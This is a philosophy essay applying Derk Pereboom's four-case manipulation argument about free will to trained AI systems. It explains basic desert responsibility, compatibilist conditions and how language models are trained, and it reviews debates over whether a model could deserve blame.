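# The four-case manipulation argument applied to trained AI systems

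## Responsibility, determinism and how a language model is made

The philosopher Derk Pereboom's four-case argument about free will concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise for anything if the past and the laws of nature settle everything people do. Pereboom starts with a man whose brain a team of neuroscientists manipulates, moves in steps to an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and contends that nothing relevant to blame changes along the way. He wrote the argument about human beings, but AI systems are a natural place to try it out because their dispositions result from people's deliberate work to a degree that no human being's do, and engineers can change those dispositions afterwards, even while a system is running. People disagree about the separate question of whether any present system could deserve blame at all.

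### Deserving blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, which are easy to confuse when a machine did the damage. Pereboom's argument is about *basic desert responsibility*. An agent who is responsible in this sense deserves blame or praise "just because she has performed the action", given that she understood its moral status, and regardless of any good that blaming or praising her would do. Pereboom's definition, from which the quotation comes, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018).

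Desert is basic when it doesn't rest on any further justification. People can say that a thief deserves his sentence when they mean only that he broke a rule and that enforcing the rule keeps theft down. This kind of desert isn't basic, because it rests on the good results of the practice. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, ascribe a view of this kind to Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas, who justify individual punishments by desert and the whole practice by its consequences. Caruso and Stephen Morris propose a test for basic desert in which an all-knowing judge hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter, reform or protect anybody. If it would still be right for the judge to treat a murderer even slightly worse than other people, the murderer is responsible in the basic sense.

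Causal responsibility requires much less. A hurricane can be causally responsible for wrecking a city, and an infant who is sick on a shirt is causally responsible for ruining it, though the infant deserves nothing for it. Machines can obviously be responsible in this way too. They can also have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart named role responsibility, which consists in having certain tasks because of one's position and implies nothing about blame. Caruso and Pereboom apply this to AI, saying that a system for locating and detonating landmines is "responsible" for that job much as a bridge inspector is responsible for inspecting bridges.

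Civil liability is a legal duty to pay for damage. It can arise when a faulty product or a pet causes damage that nobody intended, and its purpose is to compensate the victim. Someone who thinks that nobody ever deserves blame can therefore still accept civil liability. Criminal punishment is harder for them to accept in its usual form, because it also expresses the state's disapproval of the offender.

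There are also forward-looking reasons to confront or correct an agent. When someone behaves badly, we ask why they did it and whether they think it was right, and we may ask for an apology. Pereboom thinks we can still justify doing this if no one deserves blame in the basic sense, because its purpose is to protect people, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. By the same reasoning, a company that retrains a model after it gave dangerous advice doesn't have to decide whether the model deserved it.

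Giving up basic desert also doesn't stop anyone from describing what an agent is like. Albert Einstein told an interviewer in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing, since forces beyond his control determined everything. Caruso and Pereboom point out that one can agree with him and still call him an exceptionally original thinker. The free will debate is about whether anyone deserves, in the basic sense, resentment, indignation and retributive punishment, or their positive counterparts.

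Some philosophers think this puts the dispute too narrowly. *Further reflections on the free will debate and basic desert* (2019), a reply to Dana Nelkin and Pereboom, defends the claim that the free will debate could continue without basic desert. That may be true of the debate as a whole, but Pereboom's argument is aimed at basic desert, so showing that a manipulated person is causally responsible or legally liable would not count against it.

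### Determinism and the positions on it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. It could be true even if nobody could ever predict anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes two reasons for thinking that determinism threatens responsibility. The first is that determinism seems to remove the ability to do otherwise. If only one future is possible, then a person who lied could not have told the truth. The second is that if conditions in place before a person's birth guaranteed what she does, she hardly seems to be the ultimate source of her actions.

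Harry Frankfurt's work made many philosophers less interested in the ability to do otherwise. In an example modelled on one from his 1969 paper, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Unknown to Jones, a man named Black stands ready to manipulate him into shooting if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so he shoots Smith without Black doing anything. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as blameworthy as any other murderer. Philosophers still argue about whether examples like this work. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom accepts one and describes his own view as a source view. It matters to him that factors beyond the agent's control determined the action, so showing that a manipulated agent had no alternatives is not enough to make his case.

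*Compatibilism* is the view that responsibility can exist in a deterministic world, and *incompatibilism* is the view that it cannot. Compatibilism is more popular among academic philosophers. Neither view includes a claim about whether determinism is true. An incompatibilist who believes that people are responsible has to deny determinism. Philosophers call this position *libertarianism*, which is unrelated to the political kind. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism and denies that people are responsible is a *hard determinist*.

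Hard determinism has few defenders today, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on universal determinism. It is unclear how much this doubt helps the case for moral responsibility. Ted Honderich, one of the remaining determinists, argues that even if chance operates among particles, cause and effect still govern ordinary choices and the electrochemistry of the brain. Pereboom defends *hard incompatibilism*, the view that we lack basic desert responsibility whether or not determinism is true. He argues that if chance plays a part in a decision, the agent does not settle which way it goes, and so still lacks the control that desert requires. He allows that a kind of libertarianism on which agents themselves cause their decisions could in theory supply that control, but thinks it fits badly with our best physical theories.

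*Scepticism about responsibility* covers any view on which it is doubtful or false that anyone has basic desert responsibility. Pereboom uses the four-case argument against compatibilism, as one part of his case for scepticism. A reader who finds the argument completely convincing could still become a libertarian rather than a sceptic.

### What compatibilists require

Any sensible compatibilist requires more for responsibility than doing what one wants. A person having a psychotic hallucination may do exactly as she wishes, unimpeded, but few would say that she acts freely. The *compatibilist conditions* are the additional requirements that compatibilists consider sufficient for responsible action, usually provided that the agent also understands what she is doing. Four of them matter for Pereboom's argument, and Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* traces each to its philosophical source.

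The requirement that people act in character and without constraint comes from David Hume. He defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will*. Imprisonment takes this power away, and later compatibilists such as A. J. Ayer were also concerned with irresistible desires. On this view, being caused does not by itself make an action unfree. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume held that motives produce actions as regularly as causes produce effects anywhere in nature, and that custom and education "mould the human mind from its infancy". He suggested that an obliging man who gives a peevish answer has a toothache or has missed his dinner.

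Frankfurt's own condition, from 1971, is that a person must endorse the motives she acts on. He distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, from higher-order desires, which are about one's other desires. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to be moved by his craving, while a willing addict with the same craving wants to be moved by it. On Frankfurt's account, only the willing addict acts of his own free will, even though neither could have resisted.

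John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility requires *reasons-responsiveness*, meaning that the process that produces the action would recognise and react to good reasons to do otherwise. They settle on a moderate version, because if the process had to respond to every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, and if one odd reason were enough, people with insane patterns of thought would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* illustrates the moderate version with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and would not stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000. Her behaviour fits a sane pattern if she would also stop for larger sums and comparable inducements, but not if she would stop for exactly $1,000 and not for $1,001. She can still count as responsive if she keeps dancing after hearing that her mother is hurt and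 admitting that she ought to go, because Fischer and Ravizza require a fairly rich ability to recognise reasons but a weaker ability to act on them. Some of the reasons must be moral ones.

R. Jay Wallace (1994) asks whether the agent has the general capacity to understand moral demands and regulate her conduct by them. He argues that it is unfair to hold someone to a demand she lacks the capacity to meet, which is why we exempt people with certain severe mental illnesses. Someone who has the capacity but fails to use it on a particular occasion is still open to blame.

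Conditions like these may concern only what an agent is like now, or they may also concern how the agent came to be that way. Being a sunburn is a historical property in this sense, because a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Frankfurt makes responsibility depend only on the present, so if an agent has the right structure of desires, it is irrelevant where they came from. Wallace seems to be committed to the same view. Fischer and Ravizza add a historical condition, that the agent must have come to own her way of making decisions, partly by learning to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and to whom others may fairly react. The difference matters once we imagine that someone else put the whole structure in place.

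### Two kinds of manipulation

In everyday speech, manipulation means things like flattery, guilt trips and endless nagging, which leave the target recognisably the same person with mostly the same aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates this ordinary manipulation from the *global manipulation* in the free will literature, where somebody programs or reprograms all or most of an agent's mental states. The usual methods are fanciful, such as direct neural engineering or supernatural intervention, but brainwashing and extreme indoctrination also count. Philosophers have done little to connect the two kinds of manipulation. Global manipulation seems to remove responsibility, but it remains an open question whether a successful guilt trip reduces it a little.

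In the four-case argument, "manipulation" means installing motives in someone, usually wholesale. The later version of Pereboom's first case fits this definition less well, because the neuroscientists only momentarily boost the man's selfish reasoning. But they still act directly on his brain, and they know that the boost will guarantee the decision they want. Discussions of AI often use "manipulation" for chatbots that deceive or pressure their users, but here the AI system is in the position of the manipulated man.

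### Making and running a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Almost everything distinctive about a particular model lies in its *weights*, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the program turns input into output. Engineers design the overall layout of the calculation, but they do not choose the individual weights, and no one writes a line of code instructing the model to be polite.

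The program converts each word-piece of the input text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which transforms them using its own share of the weights. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. They depend on the text, so they differ between conversations, while the weights stay the same. As a first approximation, the weights are like a brain's wiring and the activations are like its momentary activity, but this comparison doesn't justify conclusions about minds.

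The weights start out as random numbers, so the model at first produces gibberish. During *pretraining*, a training program shows the model passages from a vast body of text, including books, websites and computer code, and has it predict each next word-piece. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would have made the actual next piece more probable, and adjusts the weights accordingly, repeating this over trillions of word-pieces. Much of the text consists of people explaining, arguing, apologising and lying, and a model cannot predict such text well without picking up a great deal about how people reason and what they want. Nobody decides most of what the model picks up, although developers choose which text to include.

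A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions as if completing an exam paper. *Post-training* makes it usable. Developers typically train it on examples of good replies, then use preference-based post-training, which makes the model more likely to give the answers that human or AI judges prefer. They may also have it attempt mathematics or programming problems and reinforce whatever led to correct solutions. Much of what users think of as the model's character comes from post-training, including its tone, its tendency to admit ignorance and the requests it refuses. Post-training adjusts the weights that pretraining produced, so it reshapes existing dispositions.

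After that, developers normally fix the weights and put the model to use. To produce a reply, the model takes as input the whole conversation so far, along with any instructions from the developer, and computes a probability for every word-piece in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes hundreds of these rounds. Many recent models write out long stretches of working before they answer, and that working becomes part of the text from which they compute the answer. Systems that act on a computer use the same loop, with additional software that carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text.

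A new conversation starts with no trace of earlier ones unless the surrounding software saves notes or past conversations and supplies them again. Someone who wants a finished model to behave differently can change its input text, train its weights further, or directly alter its activations as it runs (*activation steering*). Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged, so in a new conversation without the intervention the model behaves as it did before.

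## The four cases and the argument built on them

In Pereboom's argument, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman named White for his own gain, and he succeeds. Pereboom tells this story four times and changes only how Plum came to that decision. He first published the argument in a 1995 article, "Determinism al Dente", then reworked it in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014) and *Free Will* (2022). Kristin Mickelson, in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017), describes it as the revival of an older manipulation argument by Richard Taylor, and thinks most of the current interest in such arguments is a response to Pereboom.

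### What stays the same

In every case, we are to judge Plum's decision, which Pereboom treats as a mental action in its own right. Plum's reasoning is equally selfish each time, and Pereboom stipulates that exactly the same brain events underlie the decision.

In each case, Plum also meets the four main compatibilist conditions, as Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains. He meets Hume's condition because the murder is in character, given that selfish reasons usually weigh heavily with him, and his desire to commit it is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by this desire, as Frankfurt requires. He responds to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense because he would have decided against the murder if he had expected it to turn out worse for himself. He meets Wallace's condition because he can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and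 typically does so when he has little to gain by acting badly. Pereboom also assumes that Plum knows what he is doing and meets any other requirement that both sides accept.

Plum thinks the matter over, sees what he stands to gain, and does what he wants to do. Without these details, someone who hears that neuroscientists made a man commit murder may picture a sleepwalker or a man acting under a compulsion, whom any compatibilist would excuse.

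### Plum's four histories

In Pereboom's 2014 version of Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states at any time with radio-like technology. Just before he begins to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that this will inevitably lead him to decide to kill White. If they had not intervened, his reasoning would not have been selfish enough for him to kill White. Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible. He thinks a plausible explanation is that the neuroscientists' intervention determined the decision, that Plum had no control over the intervention, and that Plum would not have made the decision without it.

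In Case 2 the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly often, though not always, intending that he will one day be in circumstances that lead him to decide to kill White. He is otherwise like any other human being. Pereboom argues that the delay cannot make Plum responsible, because it would be unprincipled to excuse him if the programming happened a few seconds before the decision but blame him if it happened forty years before. According to Mickelson, Pereboom also thinks that the argument could start with Case 2 if Case 1 failed, which is a useful fallback because critics have attacked Case 1 so often.

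In Case 3, Plum grows up in a community that encourages self-interest and violence more than ours does, although it also teaches morality. No neuroscientists are involved. The community's training determines how he reasons, and it ends before he is old enough to prevent or change it. In the 2001 version, the training is "rigorous" and happens at home as well as in the community. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) describes conditioning of this kind as programming spread out over time.

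Case 4 is set in a deterministic universe. Plum is an ordinary person with a normal upbringing, and nobody has tried to make him selfish. He is still often selfish, and his reasoning leads him to murder as before. Most compatibilists would initially say he is responsible. Pereboom replies that no difference between Cases 3 and 4 could justify excusing Plum in Case 3 and blaming him in Case 4.

Pereboom's argument relies on consistency across the four cases, so it does not need people to excuse Plum spontaneously in each one. In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010) takes Pereboom to expect that people will at first hold Plum responsible in Case 3 despite his training. But anyone who has excused Plum in Case 2 must either excuse him in Case 3 as well or find something there that makes him blameworthy, and Pereboom thinks Case 3 contains no such thing.

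One notable difference is that other people shaped Plum's reasoning in the first three cases and nobody did so in Case 4. William Lycan suggested that we object to manipulation in these stories precisely because the victim is another person's puppet. Pereboom answers with an additional case, in which the neuroscientists in Case 1 or Case 2 are replaced by a machine that came into existence spontaneously and that nobody designed. If we would still excuse Plum, our verdict never depended on there being a manipulator. A compatibilist could reply that manipulation by people or machines removes responsibility, but Pereboom calls such a rule ad hoc, since the only reason to adopt it is to save compatibilism.

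Matheson regards this fifth case as pivotal. Without it, a critic such as Matt King can say that we excuse Plum because somebody manipulated him, so our verdict has no bearing on a case without manipulation. Pereboom can add another case whenever someone proposes a new difference, which is why the argument is also called the "Multiple-case Argument".

### How Case 1 changed

The neuroscientists did far more in the 2001 version of Case 1. They had created Plum, and they manipulated him by pushing a series of buttons, directly producing "his every state from moment to moment". But Pereboom also wrote that Plum would typically regulate his behaviour by moral reasons when the selfish reasons were weak.

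Mickelson, writing in 2010 under the earlier name Demetriou, argued that these two descriptions are in tension because Plum and the neuroscientists seem to be competing for control of the same brain states. On this argument, compatibilism survives whoever wins. If Plum wins, the neuroscientists have no power to interfere with his reasoning, so the manipulation is harmless and there is no longer any reason to excuse him. If the neuroscientists win, Plum is not regulating his own behaviour, so he fails conditions that compatibilists already impose.

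She also argued that Plum is not even an agent while the manipulation lasts. Normally a person's brain states help to cause the ones that follow. If the neuroscientists cause every state separately, none of Plum's thoughts produces the next, just as no frame of a film produces the next frame. Compatibilists can readily agree that Plum isn't responsible in this condition, since ordinary people's brain states still help to cause later ones if determinism is true.

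Fischer, Alfred Mele and Lynne Rudder Baker had raised similar concerns. In his reply to Fischer, Pereboom grants that constant, direct manipulation is the version most open to this kind of objection. He writes that Case 1 has to preserve Plum's agency while making it plausible that Plum is not responsible. Drawing on Seth Shabo, he tries to achieve both with a single button press. He compares the press to ordinary influences on behavior. People often behave badly after hearing disappointing news, and they tend to judge others more harshly when there is a disgusting smell nearby, but nobody thinks they stop being agents. The difference is that the neuroscientists know the button press will guarantee a decision to kill.

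The milder manipulation makes it harder to be sure that Plum is blameless. Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, objects that we don't know whether the selfish reasoning is irresistible. If the neuroscientists have given Plum only a strong urge, Fischer thinks Plum may well be responsible, although much less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer.

Pereboom answers with a hypothetical example. In Plum's exact circumstances, it takes at least 15 "egoistic strength units" to guarantee the decision. Extra units are expensive, so the neuroscientists induce exactly 15. If Plum had just received a larger pay rise than he expected, it would have taken 16 units, and he would have spared White. So the 15 units determine what Plum actually does, but would not have led to murder if his situation had been slightly different. By Fischer's own standards, then,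 Plum is not acting on an irresistible urge.

Eddy Nahmias noticed that we tend to assume the neuroscientists would have increased the dose if Plum had been more altruistic, because manipulators usually want to get their way. In an ordinary deterministic world, a more altruistic Plum might have refrained. This difference could explain why we react differently to Case 1 and Case 4. Pereboom deals with this problem by stipulating that the equipment cannot deliver more than 15 units and that the neuroscientists have no other way of bringing about the decision.

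Matheson believes that Pereboom weakened his argument significantly and unnecessarily with the 2014 version. He proposes a reading of the 2001 case in which the neuroscientists monitor Plum's brain and add only what is needed for each state to lead to the next one they want. He compares them to a friend who keeps badgering us to do something we want to do but would not otherwise get round to. On this reading, Plum's thoughts still help cause one another, so he remains an agent even though the neuroscientists control what he thinks from start to finish.

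Matheson's reading seems to answer the charge that Plum is no longer an agent, and it keeps what made the 2001 case persuasive. In the newer case, Plum does the rest of the reasoning himself after a single button press, which makes it easier to feel that he is partly to blame. Fischer's doubts about that case support this. Pereboom has nevertheless kept the single intervention. In a 2024 version that De Marco and Cyr quote in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, the main change is that the neuroscientists use optogenetic stimulation, which controls nerve cells with light.

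### The argument, premise by premise

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) reconstructs the argument with one premise covering all the comparisons between neighbouring cases. The version below gives each comparison its own line and adds the final step from Plum to everyone else. "Responsible" means responsible in the basic desert sense.

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
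2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 bears on responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in Case 2.
3. No difference between Case 2 and Case 3 bears on responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in Case 3.
4. No difference between Case 3 and Case 4 bears on responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
5. Plum in Case 4 is as good a candidate for responsibility as anyone in a deterministic world.
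6. Therefore nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything they do.

Premise 1 rests on intuition. Pereboom accepts this and says his argument is not "rationally coercive", meaning that he cannot call a compatibilist irrational if she considers Case 1 and still thinks Plum responsible. He mainly hopes to persuade people who have not yet taken a side. Most of them assume that wrongdoers deserve blame, and either see no threat to this assumption from determinism or are unsure whether there is one. Pereboom thinks neither group has faced up to what determinism implies, and he hopes a story about neuroscientists will make the implications clearer than a description of determinism alone would.

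Premises 2 to 4 contain the *no-difference steps*, the claims that two neighbouring cases do not differ in any way that bears on responsibility. This is hard to prove directly, so Pereboom challenges compatibilists to name a relevant difference, then describes a case without it in which Plum still seems blameless. Judging how well each step holds up requires a closer comparison of the cases.

Many other manipulation arguments have a simpler form, which De Marco and Cyr set out as a general schema. The first premise, "No-FR", is that the victim of manipulation is neither free nor responsible. The second, "No-Diff", is that the victim does not differ from ordinary agents in deterministic worlds in any way relevant to freedom or responsibility. It follows that those ordinary agents are neither free nor responsible. Pereboom's first premise is an instance of No-FR, and his middle cases are meant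 to support No-Diff. Mele has an argument of the same form, in which a goddess designs a fertilised egg so that the resulting man will perform a certain action thirty years later. It moves from this man to ordinary people without any intermediate cases.

### A counterexample and a generalisation

Matheson reads the four-case argument as two arguments. The first is a counterexample. Plum in Case 1 meets all the leading compatibilist conditions and is not responsible, so those conditions are not sufficient for responsibility. This argument requires only premise 1 and the description of Plum, so it would succeed even if all the no-difference steps failed.

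But the conclusion is weak, because a compatibilist can accept it and look for a further condition. An obvious one is a requirement about how the agent came to have his motives. Pereboom did not include historical conditions in his 2001 list, though he argued separately that Plum could meet them. Fischer and Ravizza require that an agent has come to own his way of making decisions, and Pereboom replies that neuroscientists could bring about this process too. Fischer objects that he and Ravizza had foreseen this and required the agent to base his view of himself on evidence in an appropriate way, but he admits that this requirement needs more work.

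The second argument generalises from Case 1 to Case 4 and reaches the strong conclusion that determinism rules out responsibility. A compatibilist cannot escape this conclusion by adding another condition that ordinary people meet, because Plum in Case 4 could meet it too. But the strong conclusion is much easier to block, because a compatibilist only has to find one relevant difference anywhere between Case 1 and Case 4. They can then accept that the existing conditions are incomplete and still believe that ordinary people in a deterministic world can deserve blame.

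### Pereboom's explanation

Pereboom also argues that the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. In 2001 he generalized this into the principle that no one is responsible for an action if it results from a deterministic process that goes back to factors beyond the agent's control.

Matheson thinks the argument against compatibilism doesn't need this explanation. If we excuse Plum even when an undesigned machine induces his brain states, we have already set aside the main reason for treating Case 4 differently. If nothing else separates the cases, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and compatibilism is false.

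Mickelson points out that the generalisation could show that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible without showing that determinism is the reason. Similarly, nobody in Norway can run a mile in two minutes, but not because of anything about Norway. Perhaps nobody could be responsible in any world. Mickelson and Neil Levy favour an explanation of this kind, which appeals to *constitutive luck*, or luck in having the traits that make one the person one is. People don't create themselves from nothing, and this would still be true if the laws of nature left room for chance. Mele's versions of the cases, which add some chance, raise a similar doubt about whether determinism is what matters.

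Matheson is right that someone who wants only to refute compatibilism can leave the explanation out. Mele has suggested this as a fallback, since it would protect the argument from critics who reject the explanation. Pereboom has more reason to keep it. If the problem were that nobody creates himself, even the self-determining agents of the kind of libertarianism he thinks possible in theory would not be responsible. The general principle also makes the last step of the argument easier, because it applies directly to everyone in a deterministic world, while the cases concern one man and one murder.

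### Hard-line and soft-line replies

Michael McKenna (2008) introduced the usual names for the two main ways of answering a manipulation argument. A *hard-line reply* challenges premise 1 by holding that the manipulated agent is responsible, or at least that nobody has shown that he is not. A *soft-line reply* accepts that the manipulated agent is not responsible, but rejects at least one of the no-difference steps by holding that he differs in some relevant way from an ordinary determined agent.

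Frankfurt takes a hard line. In a passage that Moore (2024) quotes in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, he accepts that a manipulator could give someone an entirely new character, and says that this person would be responsible for the choices it led to. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway, and in his view it makes no difference whether another person arranged them. Andrew Khoury, whom Moore also quotes, argues that compatibilists are committed to something like this, because they believe that some deterministic process is sufficient for responsibility, and there is no reason to think a manipulator could not bring about the same process.

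Khoury's argument is difficult for a compatibilist to resist, at least if the process he means includes everything that matters about the agent's history. But a compatibilist who accepts it has to say that a man can deserve blame for a murder that other people guaranteed by interfering with his brain just before he decided to commit it. McKenna tries to make this conclusion easier to accept by starting from Case 4 and reasoning back towards Case 1.

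Someone who takes a soft line has to say where in the series Plum becomes responsible, and why. Lycan's point about puppets puts the change between Case 3 and Case 4. Fischer is inclined to put it between Case 1 and Case 2, if he excuses Plum at all. He suggests that the button press in Case 1 replaces Plum's way of reasoning with one he has never made his own. In Case 2 the neuroscientists only give Plum his initial dispositions, and Fischer thinks this is not relevantly different from ordinary life, where we all start with dispositions we did not choose.

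Buckareff defends a soft-line reply to the newer version of Case 1. He compares the case to one in which a neurophysiologist knows what I intend to do and decides to produce the nerve impulses that will carry it out. My body moves as I intended, but many philosophers deny that I have acted, because the movement depended on someone else's decision. Buckareff argues that the button press undermines Plum's agency in a similar way. Any compatibilist could accept this reply, because it requires no new theory of responsibility. But he confines it to direct manipulation, so Pereboom could still begin his argument with Case 2.

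This is a common problem for soft-line replies. McKenna warns that an incompatibilist can rewrite the manipulation so that the victim meets whatever condition the compatibilist has proposed, and Pereboom did much the same when he revised Case 1. Many compatibilists therefore combine the two kinds of reply. De Marco and Cyr note that whether a view counts as hard-line or soft-line depends on the case. Fischer, for example, can excuse Plum after the button press and still hold him responsible in Case 2.

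## Whether an AI system can stand in for Professor Plum

Case 1 is a problem for compatibilists only because Plum meets all their conditions for moral responsibility and still seems blameless. If the neuroscientists had pressed their button while Plum was sleepwalking, and he had killed White in his sleep, nearly everyone would excuse him, and compatibilists would have nothing to explain. A sleepwalker doesn't weigh reasons or endorse his motives, so he would be blameless even if nobody had touched his brain.

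If an engineer rewires a thermostat so that it overheats a room, the thermostat deserves no blame, but it wouldn't have deserved any if ordinary wear had caused the fault. The rewiring therefore isn't what makes it blameless. If language models are like thermostats in this respect, every compatibilist would agree that a model in Plum's place isn't responsible in any of the four cases, so the argument would pose no problem for them. A model can replace Plum only if it could have deserved blame had nobody interfered with it.

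### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) sets a fairly undemanding standard. He holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must have *intentional agency*, meaning it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities*, or different courses of action it could take. And it must have *causal control*, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

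When List raises his arm to vote, his intention makes the difference because his arm would have stayed down without it, and would still have gone up if he had had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too fine-grained to make the difference in this sense. List defines alternative possibilities at the level of the agent, so he doesn't think deterministic software rules them out.

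List tests whether a system meets the conditions by looking at how we have to explain its behaviour. He adapts this test from Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system counts as having beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by ascribing them to it. List instead treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, much as successful explanations that mention gravity are evidence that gravity exists. He would ascribe free will only if treating the system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. List thinks a chess computer fails too, since we can describe it as following a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next.

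List's verdict on the chess computer is less secure. He concedes that one might be unable to state the rule without mentioning the computer's objective function, in which case the rule hasn't really replaced the talk of choosing. A language model also performs a fixed calculation, so every model would fail if the mere existence of such a rule were disqualifying. List seems to think that a system qualifies when it is so complex that we can't practically explain it without referring to beliefs and goals. Our verdicts then depend partly on how good our tools for studying models are, although List can reply that our need for such explanations is only evidence of agency, and evidence can change.

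List ascribes free will to the whole AI system rather than to the computer that runs it. He doesn't think that acting only when prompted disqualifies a system, because a hibernating animal is also an agent whose agency is temporarily dormant. He doesn't require consciousness either.

Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies similar conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks both meet all three conditions, and that we need to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them. Voyager is the more useful example,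 since an author can give a fictional drone any abilities the argument requires. Martela calls what these agents have "functional free will". List would drop the word "functional" because it could suggest a lesser kind of freedom.

Neither of them concludes that these systems deserve blame. List thinks that great apes probably have free will in his sense, but that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which nonhuman animals largely lack. An agent could therefore pass List's test and still be unable to stand in for Plum, who understands moral reasons and often acts on them.

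*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, argues that his conditions capture only functional autonomy. They hold that the free will needed for responsibility includes the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. They also object that a goal coded by a developer doesn't originate with the system. That objection can't settle whether a model may stand in for Plum, because Plum's selfishness in Case 1 didn't originate with him either, and the four-case argument is about whether this affects his responsibility.

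### Keshet's case against language models

Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are the wrong kind of thing to be responsible:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
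4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a liar with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We can ask the liar to justify or disown his lie because it expresses a stance he took, whereas a seizure doesn't express a stance.

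The second premise relies on a distinction between two kinds of *intentionality*, the property of being about something. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's meaning intrinsic and the reading's meaning derived. He thinks commitment requires intrinsic meaning because someone who intends to keep a promise has to understand it as hers and be able to recognise later whether she kept it.

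Keshet's third premise doesn't require indeterminism, and he regards his account as compatible with compatibilism. Most of the dispute is therefore about the fourth premise. He argues that a model only learns statistical relations between pieces of text, and he appeals to John Searle's claim that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding. He adds that a model has no single standpoint from which to endorse or disown its output, and that picking words at random doesn't supply one. In one conversation it may write that people ought to keep promises, and in another it may defend breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

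*Functionalists* reject the fourth premise, or at least Keshet's grounds for it. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it does, whatever the system is made of. Suppose a model has an internal state that arises when there is evidence of a dog, guides what the model writes and does about the dog, and changes when the evidence changes. A functionalist can call this a belief about a dog and deny that anything is missing. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so his answer works better against behaviourism. List cites findings by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models represent space and time in ways that survive changes of wording, which is the kind of internal organisation a functionalist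 would look for.

These findings don't prove functionalism. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept all of them and still accept Keshet's fourth premise. But then the support for that premise comes mostly from Searle's thesis, and the details of how language models operate add little. Some of those details are also incomplete. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining but often not of post-training.

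His point about regarding actions as one's own is harder to answer. A model by itself retains nothing from earlier conversations, so it is unclear what it would mean for the model to answer for what it did yesterday. A system that works on one long task with a record of its steps is a better candidate, since it can at least use the record to find and correct an earlier mistake.

### The compatibilist conditions, applied to a model

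Keshet also claims that models fail the compatibilist conditions because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour. But a system that learned from correlations could still respond to reasons, so it makes sense to look at how models behave. In the experiments below, a model "prefers" an outcome if it reliably picks it, which leaves open whether the model wants that outcome.

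To meet Hume's condition, a model would first need a constant character. It would have one if it expressed the same priorities however a question was worded and also acted on them. One could test for an irresistible desire by giving the model increasingly strong reasons against doing what it tends to do and seeing whether it ever stops.

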